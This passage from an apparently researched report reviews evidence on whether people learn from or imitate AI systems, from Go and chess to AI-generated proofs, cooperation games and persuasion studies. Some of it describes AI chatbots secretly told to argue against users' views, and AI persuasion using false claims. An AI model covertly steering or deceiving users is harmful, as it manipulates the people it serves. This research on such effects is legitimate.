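AlphaGo's victory may have taught Go players very little by itself. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examined 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. On average, their moves fell about 3.5 percentage points of winning probability short of the best ones found by Leela Zero, another very strong program.

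For a year and a half after the match, players could study only the games AlphaGo had played. In May 2017 DeepMind published 50 games AlphaGo had played against itself, then retired the program. Professionals debated the reasons for its moves, and their own play hardly changed. In October 2017 other developers released Leela Zero, which anyone could run. Study tools built on such programs showed players the program's candidate moves, each move's chance of winning and the likely continuation. Players could also try their own moves and see the program's reply. After that, their play improved markedly, mostly in the first 50 moves of a game.

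South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group. Men in the army had little time for Go and no powerful computer, and those who were serving when the programs appeared did not improve. The two groups did not differ significantly between AlphaGo's match and Leela Zero's release. After the release, the shortfall among players with access shrank by about 0.28 points relative to the soldiers'. Army life alone doesn't seem to explain this, because players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's match, showed no similar effect.

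In this report's terms, AlphaGo's games were a bare example and the later tools were open teaching, and only the teaching had a clear effect. Shin and colleagues conclude that players needed to see the machine's reasoning. But the tools also gave players an opponent that was always available and would analyse any position they liked, including those from their own lost games, so we can't tell from the study whether the reasoning or the practice mattered more. The programs never explained a move in words, so players still had to work out the principle behind it.

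Both studies use a machine to rate moves, so players might get high scores for resembling machines rather than for playing well. The 2020 paper eases this concern somewhat, because it found that winners' moves were closer to Leela Zero's choices than losers' moves.

The improvement lasted at least until 2021, when the data end. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that younger players improved more than older ones, and less skilled players more than the best. Before the programs, weak professionals had few chances to study with strong ones. Some players complain that everyone now opens the game in the same way. The rise in novel moves counts against this, because a game that repeats a popular opening takes longer to reach a new sequence, but it doesn't rule out a growing similarity in style.

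Soon after his defeat, Lee said AlphaGo had made him realise he must study Go more. But he retired in 2019, explaining that even the top human player could no longer be the best.

### Turning AlphaZero's ideas into chess puzzles

The Go players worked out for themselves what to learn. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead tried to extract new ideas from a machine and teach them to people. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself.

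AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, z. The researchers assumed that a concept, such as control of space, corresponds to another list of the same length, v. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present. The researchers found v in three steps.

1. They took a position and recorded the line of play that AlphaZero preferred, along with some lines it had considered and rejected.
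2. They required the concept to score at least as high in the preferred line as in the rejected one at every step, so that v·z(preferred) ≥ v·z(rejected). For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.
3. Among all the lists that met these conditions, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs. This sets most entries to zero and removes whatever the concept doesn't need.

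To avoid easy ideas, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which seldom found the right moves, on some positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns in human games explained those concepts as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games did. At these rates, about 17 of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

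Four grandmasters, all among the world's best players, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles, next saw AlphaZero's answers and calculations for them, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's answers | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
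| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king's defence, which in one variation made it worth giving up the queen for only a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster called the idea clever. They solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, but later solved two of four new ones.

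All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are tiny, and the fourth solved only one more puzzle. No comparison group tried both sets without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so the second set may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned to expect strange moves. One solved a puzzle before the lesson and missed one on the same concept after it. Several times in the final test, a player considered AlphaZero's move and then rejected it, perhaps because old habits were stronger. The study shows that the best human players can probably learn some of what machines know. It didn't test whether the grandmasters went on to win more games, or whether weaker players could learn the same ideas.

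### What simpler proofs add

Newer systems can write explanations, which AlphaZero could not. But the mathematical proofs that AI produced in autumn 2026 are in some ways harder to learn from than AlphaZero's games.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns how long it takes to find out whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a logical formula, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Many researchers believed that every method must take exponential time in the worst case. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes time that grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which is slightly slower than exponential.

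Nobody will use this algorithm to solve real problems. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. But people did learn that a widely held belief was false, and they gained an argument they could study. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) on the blog *Computational Complexity*. Simplifying a proof requires finding out which parts are necessary, so these simpler proofs are better evidence of learning than a successful computer check.

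Even a proof that is hard to follow can show people which answer to look for. In the blog post *Even more on AI and math*, a mathematician describes reading an AI's solution to one of the writer's own open problems. The proof was well written on the surface but hard to follow, with a lot of new notation and little intuition. The AI seemed to have forced its way through where most people would have looked for something simpler. The mathematician still found it helpful to know which way the problem would turn out.

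### Seventeen million lines

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been much harder to understand. Levent Alpöge released it only as computer code, 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge put the length of a written version at 60,000 pages. A version of 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, followed on November 25.

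People have verified far more of this proof than they have understood. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) describes checking every file of the proof by machine, including with a second, independently written checker, and finding no errors. He also used several AI systems to write a guide for human readers, which had reached 265 pages by November 22. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, and that inequality from thirteen further statements, but it doesn't prove any of the thirteen, which leaves a gap at the most difficult point of the argument.

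Readers had worked out the general plan almost at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides it into three steps. The first and hardest puts a limit on certain sums over prime numbers. The second shows that an exception to the hypothesis on one side of a particular line would break that limit. The third uses a symmetry to rule out exceptions on the other side.

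Alpöge has also described an idea that surprised him. Decades ago, the mathematician Sergei Stepanov developed a method for an easier version of the problem. The method relies on counting how many times a solution repeats, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition. Alpöge had found a simpler setting in which two ideas worked together, and had guided Claude towards the corresponding case. Claude then suggested imitating the repetition with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, about √X of them for a sum that runs up to X. Alpöge writes that he will do his best to understand the argument and explain it to others, and that he expects people to simplify it enormously.

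Another lesson is that the problem may not have needed a new kind of mathematics. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested in March 2026 that solving it would probably require either that or a new connection between distant fields. Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to that of the chess computer Deep Blue, which searched far more moves than a person could. If the comparison is right, mathematicians may learn less from any single insight in the proof than from seeing how far known tools can go.

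When the Riemann proof appeared, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it last of three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. A proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow, which people can read and a computer can check, ranked first. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Aaronson expects distilling the Riemann proof's ideas to take years.

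A readable account can also be unreliable. Torres describes how Bastounis and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which also describe fluids. They found that the written argument does not match the computer-checked one. Someone who studied the written version could therefore learn an argument that no computer had confirmed.

Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, values mathematics above all for reliably supporting science and civilisation, which a checked proof can do even if nobody understands it. Other theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, for example, are now secure. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports a widespread view that proofs were always a stand-in for the real goal, human understanding. He wants universities to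 reward "motivated explanations" as they have rewarded new proofs.

Hales thinks mathematics has already benefited greatly. But people who use a machine's result without understanding it benefit without becoming better mathematicians. The pace of new results also makes learning harder. In October OpenAI released 377 results, most from a single prompt, and Aaronson wrote that researchers were still struggling to digest earlier results when the Exponential Time refutation arrived.

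### Losing skills to a better machine

People also learn things from struggling with a problem that they don't learn from seeing the answer. The computer scientist Henry Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, recalls spending a couple of years of graduate school on a question in an area where AI has now gone further. In the process, he learned a lot of mathematics and found that he could solve hard problems. A student who can get the proof from a machine may never have that experience.

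Relying on a machine may even weaken skills that people already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares bowel examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI that points out suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. These were experienced doctors, so the speed of the fall is worrying. But the study wasn't randomised, and differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

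*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students that gives stronger evidence about learning. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, and others with a version that withheld the answers and gave hints written with teachers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had used it scored 17% lower in a later exam without it than students who had practised without AI. The hints raised practice scores by 127% and avoided most of the harm, but students who had received them did no better in the exam than those who had practised without AI.

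The Go professionals learned more, probably because they had to play without the machine. Tournament rules forbid its help, so studying with it helps only if the player can remember and apply the lesson alone. Shin and colleagues describe a 13-year-old professional who broke this rule in an online match in September 2020. Her moves in that match fell short of the program's by an average of about 1 point, compared with 2.4 in her other matches, but she had not become a better player.

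Most workplaces have no such rule, and often they shouldn't have one. A hospital could preserve its schedulers' skills by having them work without the machine for a few weeks each year, but patients might be worse off during those weeks.

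## Do people copy the good conduct of machines?

Go players wanted to win, so they had an obvious reason to study a stronger player. Good conduct is harder to spread, because keeping a promise or contributing to a common fund often means giving something up. An AI can influence people's conduct as a role model that they see and imitate, an adviser that tells them what to do, a partner that acts with them, or a delegate that acts on their behalf.

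An AI leads by example only when it acts as a role model, not as an adviser, partner or delegate. Suppose the hospital AI publishes its own mistakes. It is a role model if doctors notice and begin to report theirs. It is an adviser if it urges them to report, a partner if it helps them write the reports, and a delegate if it files the reports for them.

Many experiments measure how people treat a machine when they play a game with it. These experiments don't show whether people go on to behave as the machine did, but they are relevant to one reason for following an example, the wish to repay someone who has been generous.

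### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Each person played a single game for money, knowing whether the other player was a human or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same position.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then share, which gives both 70, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players choose at the same time. They get 70 each if both cooperate and 30 each if neither does, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 100 and leaves the other with nothing. Chicken is similar, except that both players get nothing if neither cooperates, and a lone cooperator gets 20. In Stag Hunt,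 a player who cooperates gets 100 if the other does the same and nothing otherwise, while a player who defects always gets 50.

| Game | People in the experiment | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 403 in both roles | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 201 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 204 | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 205 | 86% | 80% |
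| Reciprocity, last choice | 326 | 43% | 22% |

Second players in the Trust game returned an AI's cooperation less than half as often as a human's. Distrust does not explain this, since 83% had expected an AI to cooperate and 79% had expected a human to. A wish to beat the machine does not explain it either. In Stag Hunt, a player who expects the other to cooperate can finish ahead only by giving up 50 points, and people cooperated with the AI nearly as often as with a human (the difference was not significant).

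Karpus and colleagues designed the Reciprocity game to isolate kindness. By the last choice, the second player has taken a risk that could only benefit the first player. The first player can then split four stars equally or take them all. Among people who reached this point, 11 of 51 shared with an AI and 21 of 49 shared with a human. Those who took everything from an AI felt much less guilty than those who took everything from a person.

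Participants may have had no reason to feel guilty, since the AI had no use for the money. In four further experiments, Karpus and colleagues told half of the participants that the AI was earning for an institution. Second players in the Trust game still exploited it, but people feel less sympathy for an institution than for a particular person. The results suggest that gratitude gives people a weaker reason to follow a generous AI than a generous person, but they don't show that people are indifferent to good conduct.

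### The United States and Japan

This pattern may not be universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared how 600 people in Japan played the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with how 604 Americans had played them in the earlier experiments.

Second players in Japan returned a human's cooperation 66% of the time and an AI's 56% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players in Japan cooperated with humans 41% of the time and with AI 42%. Japanese players who exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, while Americans who did so rated theirs at 0.7. The Japanese players felt much the same about exploiting a machine as about exploiting a person.

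People in Japan may also exploit machines somewhat more than they exploit humans. When they could exploit their partner, they cooperated with AI 61% of the time and with humans 69%, pooled across the two games, and a larger sample might confirm a small gap. The Japanese data also come from the summer of 2021, during the pandemic, which the researchers suspect made people more cooperative in some of their later experiments. But second players in the Trust game still exploited the AI in those later experiments, so the pandemic probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the countries. Whatever the cause, people don't always respond to machines as the Americans did.

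### Talking and hitting back

These AI players were silent, and each game lasted only one round. Newer systems can talk. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model. A single exchange of messages before play raised people's cooperation from 49% to 84%, and people who promised to cooperate almost always did. Further chats added less than one percentage point. Even so, people often defected against an AI that had opened by cooperating.

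People may also cooperate more with an AI that doesn't always cooperate itself. In the experiment in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with a new partner in each of ten rounds and knew whether that partner was human. They cooperated with fair AI agents about as often as with humans, but less often with selfish agents and with agents that always cooperated.

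*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of the field, finds that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. People tend to cooperate less with partners they know to be artificial, which the review calls the "machine penalty". The review cites evidence that rewards and punishments reduce this penalty, but an actor that uses them is no longer relying on example alone.

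### Does a machine's conduct carry over to other people?

An AI with plenty to spare may not mind being exploited, but if it hopes to improve people, it should care more about how they treat one another afterwards. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) tested whether cooperation between people and bots, or the lack of it, carries over to how people treat one another. Their two experiments included 4,171 American adults.

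Each person first played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner described as either a bot or a human. Every partner was actually a program that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or played tit for tat, copying the person's previous move. Each person then played ten more rounds with a new partner who really was human.

The first partner's conduct affected how people treated the next one. In the first experiment, which had 2,053 participants, people whose partner had always cooperated were more cooperative towards a new human partner than people whose partner had chosen at random. Someone who would otherwise cooperate half the time would cooperate an estimated 65% of the time after a partner who always cooperated, and 76% after one who played tit for tat. People whose partner had always defected became less cooperative as the rounds went on. There was no sign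 that these effects were weaker when the first partner was a bot.

However, people who had played with a bot of any kind then cooperated less with the new human. For the same evenly balanced person, the estimate corresponds to a fall from 50% to about 32%. Taken together, the estimates suggest that someone who had met a bot that always cooperated would treat the next human about as well as, or slightly worse than, someone who had met a human choosing at random. The bot's good example would then roughly offset the harm of having dealt with a machine. Harrell and Traeger suspected that people feel less empathy while playing with a bot, and that this persists.

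In the first experiment, each person's new partner had always received the same treatment, so two people who had both met cooperative bots could encourage each other. The second experiment did not match partners this way. From both experiments, Harrell and Traeger conclude that tit-for-tat bots made people more cooperative towards other humans and uncooperative bots made them less cooperative.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that people pass on a machine's good conduct. But tit for tat punishes defection by defecting in return, so people may have learned that cooperation benefits them and tried it on the next person. A bot that always cooperates sets an example without punishing anyone, and its estimated effect was smaller, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Ten rounds with a stranger a few minutes later also do not show that anyone's character has changed.

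### A generous bot that nobody could pick out

In Harrell and Traeger's experiments, each person had one partner and could see exactly what that partner did. Many collective efforts are less transparent. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put a bot into a public goods game. In experiments of this kind, a human who contributes first and in public usually gets others to contribute more.

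Each group of three people and one bot played ten rounds. In each round, every player had 100 tokens, and each token put into the pot returned 0.375 tokens to every player. One type of bot always gave all 100 tokens, a second gave the group's average from the round before, and a third gave nothing. Half of the groups were told that the fourth player was human, and half that it was an AI. The final sample had 236 people.

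Neither the label nor the bot's behaviour made a detectable difference to how much people gave. In every condition, people gave roughly 40 to 50 tokens at the start and 30 to 40 by the end. Groups with the most generous bot were near the top of this narrow range, but groups with the bot that gave nothing came next, ahead of groups with the bot that matched the average. People gave an estimated 0.4 fewer tokens when the bot was called an AI, and Mutzner and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than five tokens in either direction.

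The result on behaviour is much less informative, because players saw only the group's total and their own earnings. If each of the three people gives 45 tokens, the pot holds 235 with the most generous bot and 135 with the one that gives nothing. A player couldn't tell from the total whether one member had given everything or several had given a little more than usual. Players also saw only their own group, so they had no other total to compare it with.

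Mutzner and colleagues acknowledge that the totals diluted the bot's signal, and warn against concluding that people would respond the same way to an AI whose contributions they could see. The statistical model also held constant what the other players had given in the previous round. That presumably includes the bot's tokens, so its estimate would leave out much of any influence the bot had through the total, though the raw averages were also close. The 236 people also made up only about 80 groups, or roughly 13 for each combination of label and behaviour, which is few for detecting a moderate effect.

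The experiment shows that calling one member of a group an AI does not necessarily disrupt cooperation. But nobody could see the machine being generous, so the result is not evidence that people ignore a generous machine.

When people can see what machines do, some may copy it even if they earn less by doing so. Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025), in *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, had 1,997 people play 11 rounds of a game with 20 bots. Players chose to cooperate or defect, and the less popular choice paid more. Participants saw the bots' choices after each round. The share of bots that cooperated rose from 10% to 90%, so people would have earned more by cooperating early and defecting late. Half of them shifted that way, but 30% cooperated more once most of the bots did. Telling people that the other players were bots changed their choices by only about one percentage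 point.

Some of these 30% may not have been following the crowd. The bots became more cooperative in every game, so people who became more cooperative over time for some other reason would look like followers, as would some who chose at random. Even those who did follow the bots may have been responding to how many there were rather than to the merit of what they did. Children can also copy indiscriminately. Schleihauf (2020) showed 107 five- and six-year-olds how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, and they copied pointless extra steps as readily from a robot as from a human, even after seeing a quicker way.

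### Following an AI's moral judgement

An AI can also state moral judgments. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people gave wrong answers to easy questions because everyone else in the room had. The researchers, from the Russian bank Sberbank, gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. For 12 of the dilemmas, the participants heard answers chosen to go against what most people think is right.

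One group of participants heard the answers from six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call. A second heard them from a supposed AI, which was really a set of recordings in a synthetic voice. A third heard the same kind of voice give the answers with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. A control group heard no answers. Each group had about 41 people.

Lower scores on the researchers' index mean more conformity. The group facing the six human actors averaged 1.12, the group that heard the AI's reasons averaged 1.23, and the group that heard only its answers averaged 1.56. The first two scores did not differ significantly, so a single AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six actors did, while an AI that gave only answers influenced them less.

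After answering aloud, participants wrote their answers on a private form. In the group with the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, which suggests that many people were only avoiding disapproval. The figure was 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the one that gave none. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons had changed people's minds. But people wrote their answers moments after speaking, so the change may not have lasted.

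Interviews afterwards suggest that participants deferred to the AI or were persuaded by it more than they copied it. One participant said that the AI's principles were "built into him" and agreed that it knew more about morality than the participant did, which is deference to a supposed expert. The same person said the AI had made the issue clearer, which sounds more like persuasion. Those who heard only answers often dismissed the AI as soulless or badly trained.

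In both cases the AI only advised people. It faced no choice of its own and gave nothing up, so there was no good conduct to copy. The answers it gave without reasons were the closest thing to an example, and they had the weaker effect. The experiment is also a warning about deference, because the AI's reasons swayed people towards answers that the researchers had picked for being unpopular.

It is hard to tell in which direction people changed. The paper describes the scripted answers as based on strict moral duties, but its sample of the AI's reasoning favours the option that saves more lives, and it concludes that the AI pushed people towards that kind of reasoning. Each group also had only about 41 people, so the results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

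### When an AI keeps its user honest

An AI that acts for people can make them behave well without teaching them anything. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) use a mathematical model to study what would happen next. Their "moral AI" is a delegate that can only cooperate, while the alternative is an unconstrained AI that does whatever its user wants. Everyone can see which kind the other side is using.

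In the model, randomly paired strangers play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. In Ao and Wu's illustration, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators also value mutual cooperation for its own sake, which adds 3 and makes it worth 6 to them.

Without moral AI, a conditional cooperator who thinks the other side will cooperate with probability p expects 6p from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good only if p is one half or more. Suppose 100 of 300 people are conditional cooperators. They can't recognise one another, and a third is below the one-half threshold, so everyone defects and gets 1.

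Moral AI changes this in four steps.

1. A person who uses it visibly can't defect. Conditional cooperators respond by cooperating, since 6 is more than 5, and selfish people respond by defecting.
2. A conditional cooperator who adopts it achieves mutual cooperation with the third of people who are like her and gets nothing from the rest. By her own values that is worth 6 × 1/3, or 2.
3. If she keeps the unconstrained AI, she can still cooperate with those who have adopted moral AI, and gets 1 from everyone else. Once 60 of the 300 people have adopted it, this is worth 6 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8, which is also 2. So 60 people adopt moral AI and then adoption stops.
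4. The 60 adopters now earn an average of 1 in material terms, and the other 40 conditional cooperators earn 1.4. Selfish people get 5 from adopters and 1 from everyone else, an average of 1.8.

Some people now cooperate, the average payoff for the whole population has risen from 1 to about 1.59, and no group earns less than before. But selfish people have gained the most, and Ao and Wu assume that a preference gradually becomes more common if those who hold it earn more. Their formulas then give the following path.

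| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using moral AI | Their average payoff | Selfish people's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 60% | 1.16 | 1.80 |
| One quarter | 40% | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| One fifth | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| One sixth | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the end nobody uses moral AI, everyone defects again, and the conditional cooperators' share of the population has halved. The technology improved behaviour for a while by making good people easier to exploit. If preferences spread because people imitate those who are doing well, people in this population will imitate those who cheat.

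The decline depends on how visible and how reliable the AI's constraint is. If people could tell only half the time which AI the other side was using, adoption in this example would already be zero with a third of the population willing to cooperate. Nobody would be exploited through moral AI, but it wouldn't help anyone either. If instead the constraint failed a tenth of the time, moral AI would be slightly more attractive to its users, and the decline would continue until conditional cooperators made up about 15.5% of the population rather than 16.7%.

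People cannot avoid a bad partner in this version of the model. Ao and Wu therefore also consider a version in which each side can see the other's AI and refuse to deal. If either refuses, each gets a fixed amount less than 3. There is then a stable outcome in which everyone uses moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who does not. Selfish people adopt it too, because otherwise nobody will deal with them. Everyone earns 3, and the share of conditional cooperators stops falling.

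Selfish people earn more than conditional cooperators in some of the other possible outcomes, and conditional cooperators don't earn more in any of them, so the right to refuse can stop the decline but can't reverse it. This right also restrains selfish people through the threat of exclusion, which is a penalty rather than an example.

The model is purely theoretical, and it assumes strangers who have no reputations and never meet twice. A company choosing a supplier can check the supplier's record and refuse to deal with it, so the version that allows refusal fits that case better. But if self-driving cars always give way, a driver in a hurry can push in front of one, and its passengers can't refuse to share the road with him.

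## Could a far more capable AI lead by example without controlling people?

The bots in these games were no more powerful than the people they played with. A far more capable AI would be harder to ignore, even if it meant only to set an example. It could argue for its methods better than people could argue against them, and people might come to rely on its judgement. Businesses that copied its methods could drive out those that didn't. Everyone would also know that it could impose its methods if it chose.

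### When the example can also argue

People who see an AI's results will often be able to ask it about them. Its answers are open teaching as long as it only explains, but they become persuasion once it tries to win people over. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models persuade. In four experiments, AI models and human persuaders chatted by text with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was an AI or a human.

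Three of the experiments concerned British policies. People rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position, before and after a chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI models moved them about 13 points further than a non-political chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3 points, although they had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. Professional canvassers managed 6.9 and ordinary people 4.7. In the fourth experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. An AI raised the average gift to the charity Save the Children by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that used to collect for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

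The AI seems to have beaten the debaters by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Someone who hears such an AI's case for its hospital method may therefore be persuaded by the number of arguments rather than by the method's results. An AI that knowingly makes false claims is controlling people by deceiving them.

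Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But this can still matter if, for example, a hospital board signs a contract lasting years before the effect fades.

Covert persuasion in everyday use appears to be much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary purposes. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other users kept an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

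Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question measure, the covert effect was barely statistically significant and about a tenth the size of the open one.

The covert chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the argument. Those who did changed their views little, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained discussion. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the unmodified one and were slightly less willing to keep using it. An AI that pushed harder might have more effect, but it would be easier to catch. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect such efforts by checking a chatbot's answers.

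These results are reassuring about opinions slipped into conversations on other subjects, but less so about a hospital manager who asks an AI whether to adopt its method. That conversation is already about the subject, so it is more like the one that moved people by 21 points. A far more capable AI might also find more chances to slip in its opinions than this chatbot did.

Two smaller experiments suggest that chatbots can shift moral views for at least two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from fixed rules or from consequences. Each group moved towards its chatbot's reasoning and remained closer to it two weeks later, when people answered alone. But they answered the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

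In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above the midpoint, and for strictness if they had rated it below. The arguments for leniency lowered ratings from about 7.5 to 7.0, and those for strictness raised them from 3.2 to 4.4. Neither change had faded two weeks later.

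This chatbot pushed people's ratings towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway. Teng and colleagues report checks that rule out this drift as the explanation. People also found this chatbot as likeable and convincing as a neutral one, from which Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the persuasion. That is a weak test, since people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them without thinking less of that person.

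In all of these experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. An AI leading only by example could decline to argue and keep its answers short enough for people to check. This restraint could make a real difference, since shorter, slower messages removed the AI's advantage over the best debaters.

### Handing over judgement

People can also give an AI control over their choices by asking it to decide for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

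One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest, from none to severe, for three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the AI, or leave personal decisions and actions to it. On a test set, more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

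A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of leaving moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI were rarer, though each type occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate cases were more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software.

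Users typically asked the AI, without being pushed, whether they were in the wrong or what to write to a partner, accepted the answer, and came back for the next step. Among the conversations they rated, users approved of those with a moderate or severe risk more often than average. A company that trains its AI to please users may therefore be training it to take over their decisions.

Sharma and colleagues do not regard all deference as a loss. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars can still go where they like using satellite navigation. The researchers worry about people who act on false beliefs or against their own values. They found clear signs of false beliefs taking hold in 0.048% of conversations, and of actions that people regretted in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because the researchers could see only one conversation at a time, and someone who regrets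 taking an AI's advice may never go back to tell it.

An AI that leads by example will face this problem because its success gives people a good reason to ask it what to do. A hospital that copies the AI's scheduling method can still judge the results and change the method, but one that asks the AI every morning which patients to operate on is following instructions. It can stop asking, at least until its staff lose the skills to make those decisions themselves. The AI could make this less likely by explaining the options and leaving the choice to the hospital, though the approval ratings suggest that many people would rather have an answer.

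### When refusing becomes too expensive

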